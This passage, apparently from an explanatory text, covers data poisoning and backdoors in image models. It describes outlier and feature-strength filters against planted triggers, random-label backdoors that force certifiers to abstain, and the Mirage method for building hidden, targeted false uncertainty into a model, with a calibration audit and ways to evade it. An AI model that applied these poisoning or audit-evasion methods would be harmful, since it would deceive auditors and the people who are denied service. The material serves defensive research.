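In very large collections, planted images may be too rare to form a cluster in any sample a developer examines. Huang and colleagues note that attacks on ordinary classifiers usually require changing 1% to 10% of the training images, whereas 0.01% can be enough for CLIP. They therefore look for isolated images. Let d(x) be the distance from an image x to its kth nearest neighbour in the model's internal representation. The score of x is the average of d(x)/d(o) over its k nearest neighbours o. If d(x) is 0.9 and d(o) is 0.3 for each neighbour, the score is 3, which marks x as an outlier.

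They tested this score on nine attacks with triggers. The AUC for separating planted images from ordinary ones was between 97.1% and 99.9% when CLIP used a ResNet-50, and between 71.5% and 97.7% when it used a vision transformer. The 71.5% was for a trigger added only to pictures whose captions already named the target, although that attack succeeded only 19% of the time. Since the developer chooses the network, the researchers suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any model on what remains.

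To test such cleaning, they used an extended version of the score, which raises each ratio d(x)/d(o) to a power that depends on how the images around o are spread out. Removing the 10% of pictures with the highest extended scores and retraining reduced the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. When an attack altered 0.1% of the pictures, at least 99% of the removed pictures were unaltered. Many of these may have been useless anyway, such as notices that an image was no longer available. In a more carefully assembled collection, the same filter could remove correct pictures of rare subjects, just as filtering by loss could remove waterbirds on land.

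Khaddaj and colleagues replace the assumption about clusters with one about strength. Let g(k) be a network's average performance on pictures with a certain feature when k other training pictures have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from adding one more example. Their method removes the training pictures that contain the strongest feature. They reason that if a stronger feature than the planted trigger existed, an attacker would do better to use that feature instead. The method was effective against a range of standard attacks. But a rare breed of dog can also be a strong feature by this definition, because a few extra examples greatly improve the network's accuracy on that breed. A strong feature is therefore a reason to look at the pictures, not proof of an attack.

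### Random labels as an attack

An attacker may also want a system to stop answering. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, tested such an attack with almost the same design as the smudge experiment. They added marked images with random labels to a training set of handwritten digits, increasing its size by 1%. The mark was a small white patch in one corner.

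Their system used a certifier rather than an abstention class like the DAC's. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. If it finds no proof, the system abstains and passes the image to a fallback, such as a person. Training on marked images with random labels tends to make the network's class scores similar for such images, so a small change could alter the answer and the proof fails.

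The table shows how often the system could certify its answer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Pixel change covered | Unmarked digits, after attack | Marked digits, no attack | Marked digits, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Designed for certification | 0.02 | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Designed for certification | 0.05 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 93.6% |

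The attack hardly affected unmarked digits, but in the first two rows it made the system abstain on most marked ones. In the last row the system still answered almost every time, but the networks designed for certification were right on only 8.8% of marked digits on average, so many of these certified answers must have been wrong. A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable. The same random labels can therefore cause refusals under one training method and stable errors under another.

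Refusals can take a lot of time to handle even when they prevent errors. If an automatic answer takes time c and the fallback takes time C, the average time per image is c + aC, where a is the abstention rate. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as the network. With c = 1 and C = 1,000, the abstention rates in the first row raise the average time for a marked image from 118 to 845. An attacker who submits many marked images could overwhelm the people who review them.

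### When the owner trains in the doubt

The owner of a model may also have a reason to make it refuse. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender's model gives low confidence for these people, so the lender appears cautious when it sends them through a long review that many will abandon.

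To show that this is possible, the researchers developed a training method called Mirage. It uses ordinary cross-entropy for most inputs. For the chosen group, it trains the network towards a nearly even set of probabilities, in which the correct class has

ε + (1 − ε)/C

and every other class has (1 − ε)/C. Here C is the number of classes and ε is a small advantage for the correct one. With 20 classes and ε at 0.15, the correct class has a probability of about 0.19 and each of the others about 0.04. The network still ranks the correct class first, but any reasonable confidence threshold will make it abstain.

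In one demonstration, researchers took a network that sorted CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories and reduced its confidence only on willow trees. Its accuracy on willows was 92.0% before and 92.2% afterwards, and its overall accuracy barely changed. In another, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs became uncertain only about white men, and its accuracy for this group went from 61.7% to 61.8%. An audit that measured only accuracy would have missed both changes.

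This case involved no planted mark, and every willow had the correct label in training. The network's uncertainty therefore came from neither wrong labels nor unclear pictures, which is another reason not to treat an abstention as evidence that an image is unreliable.

### Checking whether the doubt is real

The proposed check compares the network's confidence with its accuracy. When a well-calibrated network is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. The auditor sorts the network's answers on a reference set into bins by confidence and calculates the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin. A bin with an average confidence of 0.19 and an accuracy of 0.92 has a gap of 0.73. On CIFAR-100, the gap in the bin that Mirage targeted was 0.58.

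The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. It rose from 0.066 to 0.182 on CIFAR-100. But willows made up only 1% of the data, and moving 1% of the answers between bins can change this average by at most 0.02. If the reference set had the same proportion of willows, most of the increase must have come from changes in confidence on other images. The gap in each bin is a better test for a small group, and the proposed audit checks every bin against a limit.

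The lender might not want to reveal its model, or might show the auditor a different one. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, in this case the model's parameters. The lender commits to one model and proves that this model produced the confidence values and that every gap is within the limit. The proof has to cover the gaps because a model can run correctly and still have the false uncertainty built into its parameters.

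The proof takes less than a second per person for small models that process tables of data. For the face photographs, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The check also can't detect that the network refuses willows if the reference set contains none, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed pictures of the targeted group. An owner can make detection harder by choosing a larger ε. At ε = 0.5, confidence on willows would be about 0.53 and the gap about 0.39 instead of 0.73, but the lender would then find it harder to separate the targeted group from cases of ordinary doubt. A large gap doesn't prove bad intent, because networks can become badly calibrated by accident. The researchers say a failed audit should lead to further investigation.

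A calibration check would not detect every way of producing refusals. Suppose an owner gives random labels to the training pictures of one group, and the network then assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten classes for pictures from that group. It will be right on about 10% of new ones, so its confidence matches its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues say that altering training data could have a similar effect to Mirage, but is harder to control and may reduce accuracy. An auditor can look for that loss by switching abstention off and using reliable labels to measure accuracy separately for each group. This test would detect the network trained on random labels but not Mirage, which the calibration check would detect.
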